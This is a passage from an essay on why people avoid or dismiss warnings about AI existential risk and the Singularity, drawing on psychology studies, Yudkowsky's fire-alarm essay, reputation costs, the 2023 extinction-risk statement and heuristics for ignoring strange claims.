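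A Singularity would threaten the present order about as thoroughly as anything could. It might end paid work, and with it the reasons people give for some being rich and others poor. People attached to these arrangements have a motive to look for flaws in the argument. Feygina's result also suggests that they might listen more willingly to an advocate who talked about protecting what they value than to one who said everything was about to change.

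Steven Shepherd and Kay studied avoidance more directly in a 2012 paper on subjects such as the economy and energy. They found that people who felt they didn't understand a complicated problem depended more on the government to deal with it, trusted the government more, and avoided learning about the problem, especially when it seemed urgent. AI is also complicated, and people often end a conversation by saying "I'm sure somebody is looking into it." But they may just be delegating sensibly, since nobody can study every danger.

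One of the theory's bolder claims is that disadvantaged people will sometimes defend the system more than the people who benefit from it do. Mark Brandt tested this in 2013 with large surveys from many countries and found little consistent support. The simpler claim, that many people dislike hearing that their society is in trouble, doesn't depend on the bolder one.

### Investment in one's work

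AI researchers have heard of the subject, but they have an unusually strong reason not to dwell on it. The most detailed account comes from Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed deep learning, the method behind modern AI. His *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* describes how he changed his mind in 2023, after working in research since 1986.

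He had read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019, and understood the argument that people might lose control of superhuman AI. But he hadn't absorbed what it meant for him emotionally. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophic outcomes. He thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, that society would enjoy great benefits first, and that nobody could design safety measures for systems that didn't exist yet.

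When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, which he had been trying to add to AI himself. He revised his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence, and signed an open letter calling for more caution. He found it painful to think that he might have contributed to something very destructive, and he writes that on some days he wishes he could brush such thoughts away.

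Bengio was protecting what economists call a belief investment, which is the time, money or effort that someone has committed because of a belief. Golman and colleagues suggest that people avoid information that might show the investment was a mistake. Even small commitments seem to have this effect. In one experiment, managers from German firms first decided on their own whether an imaginary company should relocate, then joined groups that could ask for further arguments. Every group asked for more arguments for the majority's decision than against it, and the imbalance was greatest when all the members agreed.

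But Bengio's account doesn't show that his investment caused him to avoid the subject. He was recalling his motives after he had changed his mind, and he also says he was calm earlier because the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He changed his view when the systems improved, as someone with no motive to avoid the subject might have done. He doesn't claim to be free of bias now, and he asks people with strong positions on either side, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

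Bengio had read the argument and could say why he thought the danger was distant, so he hadn't dismissed it by the definitions used here. He had examined it without letting it affect him much, and very few surveys would detect that.

### Futures that sound too good

People sometimes also avoid hopeful predictions. The biomedical researcher Aubrey de Grey believes that medicine could bring ageing under control, and he noticed that many people respond to this idea by defending ageing. They say that long lives would be boring or that dictators would never die, and they seem to regard these problems as a reason not to try. De Grey calls this the "pro-aging trance".

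He thinks it began as a sensible way to cope. As long as nobody could do anything about ageing, people were better off accepting it than spending their lives dreading it. Someone who then tells them a cure is possible threatens that acceptance, because they have to start hoping with no guarantee that the cure will come in time. It feels safer to decide that they never wanted it.

De Grey based this on his experience of arguing with people, but a study that Golman and colleagues describe gives it some indirect support. The researchers followed patients for six months after bowel operations that left them with an external bag. Some of the operations were permanent, and others were potentially reversible. The patients with permanent operations became steadily happier, until they were about as satisfied with life as the general population. Those with potentially reversible operations started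 out slightly happier but grew increasingly miserable, apparently because they couldn't get used to a condition that might end.

This seems to conflict with the finding that people are much more willing to take a medical test when there is a treatment. The difference may be that people can get the treatment now, but can only wait for a cure for ageing or a superintelligence that solves everyone's problems. In the model, this sort of hope increases D without increasing p.

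The trance de Grey describes can't explain every objection to long life. In a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56 percent of American adults said they wouldn't want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to 120 or beyond. Many of them may have had good reasons, such as fear of outliving their friends or their money. De Grey's label also makes it too easy to treat an opponent's argument as a symptom of the trance instead of answering it.

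### What two advocates have noticed

In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, David Wood, a British futurist who regularly argues about advanced AI, blames fear for other people's refusal to listen. He thinks many critics dread that humanity will go extinct or fall to second place, and that some also hope, perhaps without admitting it, that the mind is a soul that no machine could match and that will survive the body. He thinks these feelings make them too ready to accept reassuring arguments, such as that the field is overhyped or that we could always pull the plug. He proposes countering this with a believable, hopeful account of how people could steer AI towards a good outcome. The evidence on helplessness suggests that this might work, though Wood warns that it is dangerous to win arguments through emotional appeal.

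Igor Ivanov uses invented characters to describe five reasons people dismiss the existential risk from AI. A manager at a technology company wants the money and the career. A scientist who has coped with stress since childhood by denying its causes does the same with AI. A young researcher drops her slides on extinction because the earlier speakers sounded so confident. A podcast host can't picture how the disaster would happen. A software developer finds the people who warn about AI so emotional that he stops taking in what they say. Only the manager and the scientist are clearly avoiding what the risk would mean for them.

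Wood and Ivanov offer observations rather than experiments, and neither counted how many people fit his description. Both think critics underestimate the subject, so they may be inclined to see fear where there is only disagreement. Ivanov says there are also rational arguments against the risk, but he chose not to discuss them. One of his readers recalled a simpler obstacle, which was that the conclusion "just sounded silly", even though the reader had found the warnings fairly convincing and had no coherent argument against them.

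### People who expect the end of the world

Many Americans believe that the world will end soon, which suggests that people don't generally avoid frightening ideas about the future. Matthew Billet and three colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans for a study published in 2026, and about a third agreed that the world would end within their lifetime, according to *Apocalypse now?*, a statement from Billet's university, UC Irvine.

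That figure may not hold for the country as a whole, because the researchers recruited people from a range of religious groups. "The end of the world" can also mean a divine judgement followed by something better, which is different from human extinction. The Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues mostly thought extinction unlikely within a hundred years.

Billet and his colleagues measured five beliefs people hold about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence they personally have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. They then randomly assigned each participant to read about one kind of global risk. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) lists the kinds as economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological, and gives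 unregulated AI as an example of a technological risk.

People who thought humans would cause the end of the world saw the risks as more severe. So did those who thought the end was near, and they were more willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget on the problem. People who thought a divine force would cause the end were less willing to support such measures. These patterns remained when the researchers controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

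Believing that a catastrophe is close doesn't necessarily make people give up or look away. Their response seems to depend partly on whether they think humans are responsible. People who felt they had some personal control over the outcome were also more willing to accept drastic action, which fits the evidence on helplessness. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe their own actions matter and a utopia will follow.

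People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but puzzlingly, they were also more supportive of extreme measures against it. Because this was a survey, it can't show that beliefs about the apocalypse cause attitudes to risk, since someone who already wants drastic action on AI may come to think of the danger as urgent and man-made.

The survey also shows that little of this research deals directly with the Singularity. If the groups were equal, only about 280 people read about technological risks, and none was asked to consider an argument that AI could improve itself. The other experiments were about investments, diseases, court cases and the climate. A direct test would give everyone the same article about an intelligence explosion, tell half that it concerned their own jobs and children, and record who stopped reading. Some readers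 could also be told at the start that the article ended with something useful they could do. If motivated avoidance matters much here, the personal threat should make more readers stop, and the promise of something to do should keep some of them reading.

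## The social cost of raising the subject

The man's daughter has been listening too. She finds her aunt's prediction plausible and wants to hear more. But her father is smiling, her mother is looking at her plate and nobody else seems worried, so she asks for the potatoes instead. Her mother notices and concludes that even young people aren't worried.

### The smoke-filled room

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley showed in 1968 how this kind of silence can keep itself going. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, they then released white smoke through a vent in the wall and watched through a one-way mirror as the room filled. Yudkowsky gives the results in an old blog post, *Bystander Apathy*:

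| People in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75 percent |
| Three students | 38 percent |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 percent |

If three students each had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke and didn't influence one another, at least one would report it about 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.25³). For that figure to fall to 38 percent, each student's chance would have to fall to about 15 percent. The 38 percent is rough because it comes from only three groups out of eight, but if being in a group made no difference, it would be almost impossible for five of the eight groups to stay silent.

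One explanation is that everybody hopes somebody else will take responsibility. The other is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately share a view and each believes the others do not. A student who sees the smoke is worried but doesn't want to look foolish, so she keeps a calm face and glances at the others. They are doing the same, and she takes their calm as a sign that there is no fire.

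Bystanders aren't always so passive. Researchers who studied video of real public conflicts in three places found that at least one bystander stepped in about 90 percent of the time, and that this was more likely when more people were watching. According to Skeptoid, a podcast about popular misconceptions, this appears to overturn Latané and Darley's findings. But a fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam. Someone can also be more likely to act in a large crowd even if each person is less likely to. If ten bystanders each have a 21 percent chance of stepping in, at least one will do so about 90 percent of the time.

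A prediction about AI is more like smoke filling a room than a fight, because people can't tell by looking whether there is an emergency. It is less clear whether pluralistic ignorance keeps people quiet about such predictions. Most of the people Coleman and colleagues surveyed gave human extinction a chance well above zero, but for pluralistic ignorance to explain their silence, they would also have to believe that their neighbours don't.

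### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

People react quickly to a fire alarm even though it is rather poor evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky says in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that he can't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. Smoke coming under a door is stronger evidence, but an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody loses face by walking out.

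Yudkowsky argues that no event will remove the social cost of raising the subject of AGI until somebody has built it. One reason is that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not expect it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised one. People also say "fifty years" when that estimate is correct. Not knowing how to do something feels much the same in both cases, so an expert can't tell from the feeling which case he is in.

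Impressive achievements in AI don't settle the matter either, because anyone can argue that the task was easier than it looked. Some people once thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that winning at chess didn't require it.

Yudkowsky also doubts that experts who confidently say AGI is far away have a model of how the field will progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far away, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything.

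Yudkowsky cites a survey of researchers as further evidence. Researchers asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people collectively expected an even chance of it within 44 years. Those asked about automating every occupation expected it to take 121 years. Yudkowsky thinks they gave the answers that seemed socially desirable. A reader suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the second group had just estimated dates for a series of particular jobs and chose a later date for all occupations to be consistent.

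He suggests that readers test their own hesitation by imagining that they give AGI a 50 percent chance within some number of years, and that everyone else on Earth gives the same figure and agrees on what to do about it. If acting on that number then feels much easier, uncertainty about the date wasn't what was holding them back.

Nine years later, Yudkowsky seems to have been right that no single achievement would settle the argument. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art, driving cars and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as possible signs. AI has done all of these, yet most people did not conclude that AGI was about to arrive. Yudkowsky had also expected some researchers to wait until an AI seemed pretty smart in conversation. After ChatGPT came out, a reader commented that it seemed pretty smart to him and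 asked whether it was already an AGI.

This is only moderate support, because any event that people argue about counts in the claim's favour, which makes it hard to refute. Yudkowsky also expected people to go on fearing that they would look stupid or frightened if they talked about AGI as imminent, perhaps until very near the end. The record on this is mixed. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, notes that the risk to human survival from AI had been discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held a summit on AI safety in November 2023. Governments can hold a summit without thinking AGI is close, but people were evidently able to discuss the danger without first agreeing on a sign that AGI was near. Yudkowsky did allow that respected scientists might change what others felt able to say.

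Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. AI researchers could perhaps prepare in a similar way, by agreeing in advance on what they will do when a system reaches some level of ability. They would still have to reach an agreement, but they could do so before anyone had to admit to being frightened.

### Idiosyncrasy credits and weirdness points

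Sandberg's idea of social silliness is about how a message looks when the wrong people believe it, but the speaker's own reputation can suffer too. In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, Hollander (1958) proposed that each member of a group has a balance of goodwill, which he called idiosyncrasy credit. It determines how far members can depart from what the others expect before the others punish them. Members earn credit by being good at what the group does, or through qualities such as friendliness or status outside the group. They lose it by behaving oddly, and when it runs out, the others no longer regard them as part of the group.

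Hollander also proposed that a person of high status loses less credit than a marginal member for the same behaviour. Suppose an eminent professor has 100 credits and a new lecturer has 20, and both tell a department meeting that AI may kill everyone. If the professor loses 5 credits each time and the lecturer loses 10, the lecturer will have none left after raising the subject twice, while the professor will still have 90 and can
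keep raising it without losing his place.

The numbers are invented, and Hollander was setting out a theory, not reporting an experiment. Studies that Phillips (2001) summarises complicate the theory by suggesting that people of middle rank in a group conform most. Those at the top feel secure enough to deviate, and those at the bottom feel free to defy convention. If that holds for AI, we would expect famous scientists and outsiders to talk about the Singularity while mid-career researchers kept quiet. Someone who heard about it mostly from outsiders might reasonably assume that it was mainly outsiders who believed in it.

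*You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* (Wildeford, then known as Peter Hurford, 2014) advises effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, to treat weirdness as a limited resource. Someone who asks his friends to become vegan, sign up to have their bodies frozen, support open borders and give half their income to an AI research institute will probably persuade them of nothing. He would do better to pick one cause and look conventional otherwise.

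Wildeford wondered whether the movement should leave AI risk to specialists and talk about it less elsewhere. He was sympathetic to the subject, so his suggestion shows how people can keep quiet about an idea they take seriously. If enough of them do, others will underestimate how many people take it seriously.

He admitted that his evidence wasn't strong. A commenter quoted in *You have a set amount of weirdness points. Spend them wisely* (2014) summed up one objection, that sharing an unorthodox belief can make people more likely to listen to you on other topics. "A set amount" is also misleading if Hollander is right that a person can earn more credit. The advice is hardest on people who already seem odd for reasons they can't help, such as how they look or speak, since they would have few points left for unusual opinions.

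A whole field can lose credibility this way. The philosopher Huw Price helped found the Cambridge centre that the press covered with pictures of Terminators in 2012. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), he recalls telling the astronomer Martin Rees that some of the issues they wanted to study were regarded as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that was why the project mattered. They hoped Cambridge's name would make the issues more respectable.

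Price calls the problem a reputation trap. Scientists avoid a disreputable subject because studying it would make them disreputable too, and those who study it anyway can't restore their reputations by argument, because no one respectable will listen to them. His main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can occur at close to room temperature. It is an awkward choice, because most physicists who ignore cold fusion think it failed its tests. Price accepts that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. He thinks we can usually wait for scientists to find out which are right, but that waiting may do too much harm when the idea is a warning about a catastrophe.

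### The uneven payoffs of a warning

Someone who warns of a disaster will probably be embarrassed if it turns out to be a false alarm. Even if the warning is correct, he may get no credit, because if people listen and prevent the disaster, nobody sees that he was right.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a probability p that a danger is real. If she warns people and is wrong, she loses 10 units of reputation. If she is right, she gains 20. Speaking is worth it for her only when

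20p > 10(1 − p)

which means p must be above one third. Now suppose the disaster would cost society 1,000 units, her warning has a 10 percent chance of preventing it, and a false alarm would cost society 5. Society gains from the warning when

100p > 5(1 − p)

or when p is above about 5 percent. If she thinks the probability is between 5 percent and 33 percent, everyone else would be better off if she spoke, and she would be better off keeping quiet. If a successful warning brought her no credit at all, she would never have a selfish reason to give one.

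The engineers who worked on the space shuttle *Challenger* gave their warning anyway. Price describes how Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, warned six months before the launch that the seals might fail. The day before the launch in January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them after NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled". The shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. If NASA had postponed the launch, the crew would have lived, and Boisjoly might have been remembered as the man who delayed a shuttle because of the cold.

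Institutions can make false alarms less embarrassing for the people who raise them by planning for them. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false positives to avoid missing a heart attack. A doctor who sends a healthy man for tests has followed the procedure, so she doesn't have to worry that her colleagues will laugh at her. Someone who brings up superintelligence at a dinner party has no such procedure to rely on.

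### Laughter at the White House

On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked at a White House press briefing whether the government would regulate AI. Elon Musk and hundreds of others had just called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre gave a sober answer about the administration's published principles. Doocy then told her that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had said that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she would agree that this did not sound good. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) gives the exchange in full.

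Jean-Pierre laughed and told Doocy that his delivery was "quite something". The Independent reports that several others in the room laughed too. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre repeated that the government had a comprehensive process in place. When he asked whether the president was worried about AI becoming self-aware, she said they were taking the matter very seriously.

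The expert was Yudkowsky. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes his fuller statement that everyone's death was the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions. The laughter doesn't prove that anyone in the room rejected this. Doocy's understatement was funny, and Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery, not on the forecast. But a reporter who was privately worried couldn't have told whether the others were laughing at the delivery or the forecast. There may have been several such reporters in the room, each thinking they were the only one.

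### Labels for the speaker

A listener who doesn't laugh may instead label the speaker, for example as a religious believer. Price cites a July 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about existential risk from AI "sound closer to a religion than research". The charge is strongest as a point about track records. Like many older prophecies, the Singularity promises a transformation and an end to death, and a small group of people say they can see it approaching. Those prophecies failed, so we might suspect that this one also spreads because it satisfies a wish. This is some reason to begin with a low probability, but it doesn't help estimate k. Whether believers' motives count against their claim is a separate question.

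When the man at dinner jokes that his sister-in-law has joined a cult, he is talking about her friends, and the joke has a serious point. If a hundred people work and live together and depend on the same donors, their agreement may be little better as evidence than one person's opinion, because any of them could lose a lot by disagreeing. A private vocabulary also makes the group's beliefs harder for outsiders to check. Even on LessWrong, a friendly forum, one reader complained that Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms was full of his pet expressions, and another worried that people without the background wouldn't follow it.

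The word "doomer", used for someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, makes a forecast sound like a gloomy temperament. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar charge when it complained about "fearmongering narratives". The best argument for the charge is that people who spend their careers on a catastrophe are mostly people who found the case for it convincing, so their average estimate will be high even if the case is weak. But people who expect disaster from AI are also less likely to take a job building it, which should make the average estimate among AI developers too low.

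The same editorial made the marketing charge, saying that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. A chief executive who warns that his product could end the world is also saying that it is powerful, and he may welcome rules that his smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler account of the investment boom, in which ChatGPT attracted the money and the pace of development then made people worry. The charge also fits executives much better than academics such as Stuart Russell, who have no chatbot to sell.

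It is hard for one person to be both a sincere cultist and a cynical salesman. But a listener who applies whichever label is convenient will always have one that fits, without knowing what the speaker said.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction charge is more substantial, because it could be right even if the speaker is honest and the danger is real. *Nature*'s editors wanted people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI already poses risks, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Britain's House of Lords also said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. One of that article's authors argues that wealthy countries' talk of existential risk promotes investment and ignores people who are suffering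 now.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this charge with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups.

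The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI was of causing an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of how capable AI was of causing immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and did not clearly change in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from those harms. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

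In one contrary result from the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms as less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would be expected to pass the usual test by chance even if none were true. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance.

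So the charge looks weak as a claim about what individuals worry about, at least just after they read a few headlines, but it may still be right about institutions. A parliamentary committee can't use the same afternoon to discuss both superintelligence and biased loan decisions, even though a person can rate both problems as more worrying at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. We could learn more by comparing how legislatures and research funders divided their time and money before and after 2023.

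Price replies that governments need to deal with both kinds of risk, and that decisions about today's systems will limit what anyone can do about later ones. He accepts that time and money are finite. That seems right, but any two problems compete for time and money, and people seldom accuse cancer researchers of distracting the public from heart disease.

### How asteroids stopped being funny

Astronomers who warned about asteroids used to be laughed at too. Edmond Halley suggested centuries ago that a comet might hit the Earth, and since 1980 many scientists had blamed an impact for the death of the dinosaurs. Yet Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, remembered a "giggle factor" from the early 1990s. In an interview reposted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), he says people would laugh and ask when the last impact was.

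In 1992 a NASA study for Congress proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a systematic search for asteroids large enough to endanger civilisation. In testimony published by SpaceRef (2002), a scientist who presented the study's conclusions to a House committee in 1993 recalled very little support outside the committee room.

In 1993, Carolyn and Gene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet that had broken into pieces and was heading for Jupiter. Astronomers around the world watched the pieces strike in July 1994, and the dark marks they left were visible through small telescopes, so nobody could still deny that such impacts happened.

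Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years. *Internet of Spacecraft for Multi-planetary Defense and Prosperity* (2022) dates this mandate to 1994 and traces it to the 1992 study, so the comet seems to have helped a proposal that already existed. *Surface Properties of Asteroids from Mid-Infrared Observations and Thermophysical Modeling* (2012) says the survey began in 1998.

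In 2000, six years after the collision, the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported that American astronomers were still struggling with the giggling, and that NASA was years behind schedule, largely because it was spending only $2 million a year on the search. Astronomers still reached the original goal, slightly late. In 2005 Congress asked for 90 percent of the asteroids wider than 140 metres to be found by 2020, but *LSST Science Book, Version 2.0* (2009) says that this was still unfunded four years later. NASA has since crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid moon to see whether it could move it. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, 2025) reports that the impact changed the moon's speed by 2.6 millimetres a second. With years of warning, a push of that sort might be enough to make an asteroid miss the Earth.

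The collision with Jupiter made asteroid impacts a respectable subject, but it wasn't a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because it gave no reason to think that anything was about to hit us. He may have underestimated the possibility that an event could likewise make AI risk respectable without showing when the danger would arrive. Asteroids had other advantages, though. Scientists can estimate how often they strike by counting craters and tracking orbits, and looking for them is cheap and threatens nobody's business. An accident involving AI could also change minds, but people would argue about whether to blame the machine or its operator, and some of the proposed remedies would cost large companies a lot of money.

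### Signing together

In May 2023, two months after the laughter at the White House, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They put it in the same class as nuclear war and pandemics, which they called "societal-scale risks", and wanted the whole world to make reducing it a priority. By signing together, they made it much less socially risky for each of them to speak. They also created some of the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thought no event would supply, since anyone who read the list could see who was worried and knew that others could see it too.

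The statement contained no date, no probability, no account of how the extinction would happen and no request to stop building AI, which must have made it easier to sign. Dismissals continued, with *Nature*'s editorial and the *Washington Post* article both appearing within about six weeks. But a critic who wanted to call the worry a fringe belief now had to explain why so many prominent people in the field had signed.

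Employees of AI companies followed with their own letter in July 2026. Hollander's theory implies that most of them had built up less credit for voicing unusual views than a famous professor or a chief executive, and they could also lose their salaries if they annoyed their employers. Because they took a greater risk by signing, their signatures are better evidence that they meant what they signed.

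The forecast Doocy read out is still much easier to laugh at than the 2023 statement. Both are about everyone dying, but Yudkowsky said it would probably happen and that only an indefinite halt could prevent it. The man's sister-in-law would get a politer hearing if she talked about "societal-scale risks", but her niece might not realise she meant the end of the world.

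## When refusing to examine the claim is reasonable

The sister-in-law eventually gets a polite hearing, and as she leaves she hands the man a 400-page book about superintelligence. He puts it on a shelf and never opens it. He has a job, and people are always telling him surprising things that nearly always turn out to be false, so he leaves the book unread without being frightened or embarrassed by it.

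### What it costs to look

Suppose the man needs 10 hours to examine a strange claim properly, and finding a true one would be worth 5,000 hours of his time because of what he would then do differently. If one strange claim in 1,000 is true, examining one gains him 5 hours on average but takes 10, so he is right to refuse. If one in 100 is true, he gains 50 hours on average and should read the book. He breaks even if one in 500 is true.

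Before he reads the book, he may not be able to tell whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 1,000. The value of knowing also depends on who he is. A private person can't do much about an intelligence explosion, so 5,000 hours may be too high an estimate for him, while a government could do far more with the same knowledge. He could therefore be right not to read the book even if his government would be wrong to ignore it.

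Sandberg, who coined the term "silliness heuristic", has a rule for how much effort to put into checking whether a claim deserves to be taken seriously. The effort should be proportional to how likely you think the claim is, how much it would matter if true, and how much future effort you would save by checking now. For example, someone who hears about superintelligence every week might save time by examining it once.

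The man also doesn't have to choose between refusing and reading 400 pages. He could spend a quarter of an hour on each strange claim and study only the ones that survive. Suppose this quick check lets through 90 percent of the true claims and 5 percent of the false ones. Here is how he would do over 1,000 claims, one of which is true:

| Policy | Hours spent | Average hours gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
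| Refuse them all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study them all | 10,000 | 5,000 | −5,000 |
| Check them all, study the survivors | about 760 | 4,500 | about 3,740 |

With these numbers, the check is worth doing as long as it lets through fewer than about 42 percent of the false claims, so it doesn't have to be very good. In fifteen minutes the man could find out whether anyone who knows the subject takes the claim seriously, what the best-known objection is, and whether the advocates have an answer to it.

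In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, the AI researcher David Krueger lists the quick checks that he thinks lead his colleagues to ignore existential risk from AI. For example, they may dismiss the risk on the grounds that only outsiders worry about it, that it comes from science fiction, that nobody can test it, or that the systems they train themselves are "dumb as doorknobs". Krueger thinks researchers shouldn't refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect, but he is ambivalent about whether they have any obligation to look into the subject if they have only seen a few headlines about Elon Musk.

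One reader, a senior safety researcher, complained that Krueger had written some of these checks as strawmen, since he knew that insiders were worried too. The criticism is fair, but people do use such checks, and they get the wrong answer if they have the facts wrong. The answers can also go out of date. Leading AI scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so anyone who checks can now see that outsiders aren't the only ones worried, and AI systems have improved a great deal since Krueger compared them to doorknobs.

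Another reader accepted only part of the objection about testing. He had stayed out of the field for years because it is hard to do good research on a problem when you get only one attempt and no feedback along the way. But he argued that a person who trusts only verified claims can't act on any warning about the future.

### Distrusting your own judgement

Some people refuse to listen because they know that a clever speaker could convince them of anything. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defended them in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and thought Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals when he read them, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, some of them almost as persuasive as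 Velikovsky. Their theories contradicted one another, so they couldn't all be right. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

He points out that this is correct Bayesian reasoning. When an argument convinces you, your new odds on the claim should be your old odds multiplied by how many times more often such arguments convince you when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose you start at 1 percent, and arguments for true claims convince you 90 percent of the time. If arguments for false claims also convince you 90 percent of the time, a convincing argument should leave you at 1 percent. If they convince you only 30 percent of the time, it should move you to about 3 percent.

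A law student who read the essay offered eugenics as an example. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the United States Supreme Court upheld a state's compulsory sterilisation law, and the student found that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. He may simply have refused to be persuaded by a good argument.

Alexander admits that this policy has drawbacks. What sounds weird depends on the people around you, and in some circles it is weird to say that astrology doesn't work. If everyone refused to follow strange arguments, no one would discover that something basic was wrong. In practice he trusts his own reasoning in most areas, except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

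The policy also works less well for AI than for ancient history. Alexander could rely on archaeologists, who agree that Velikovsky was wrong. A listener who distrusts his own judgement about AI has to rely on people who study AI, who disagree with one another. He can reasonably decline to let the sister-in-law's book persuade him, but he then has to take a nonzero probability from the experts.

### Rules that are nearly always right

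Alexander has also written parables about relying too much on a good heuristic. A security guard at a pillow shop learns that every noise in the night is the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9 percent of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it could do his job. A rock could also replace a futurist who says that no new invention will change everything, even though he has a better record than all his rivals.

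This is quite a good defence of the man at dinner, because it isn't his job to catch the rare exceptions. Alexander thinks that people who are often tempted by ridiculous-sounding ideas should value the rule that such ideas are wrong, which he imagines written on a rock. The trouble starts when they consult experts who are secretly relying on the same rule. Suppose the man is 99.9 percent sure that a claim is false, and two experts tell him they are sure as well. If each had independent evidence that made the claim ten times less likely, he could raise his confidence to 99.999 percent. If they were only using the same heuristic as him, his confidence should stay at 99.9 percent.

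Experts can also do this for a long time without being caught. In another of the parables, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. She punishes false alarms and promotes the advisers who always say the volcano is safe. The chance that it stays quiet for 500 years is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, so advisers who know nothing about volcanoes would probably keep a perfect record for five centuries.

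### Pascal's mugging

Sandberg's rule of giving more effort to a claim when more is at stake has a weakness, because anyone can get your attention by claiming higher stakes.

In *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and says he has magical powers and will reward him tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can do this and will keep his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, so Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100. He sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

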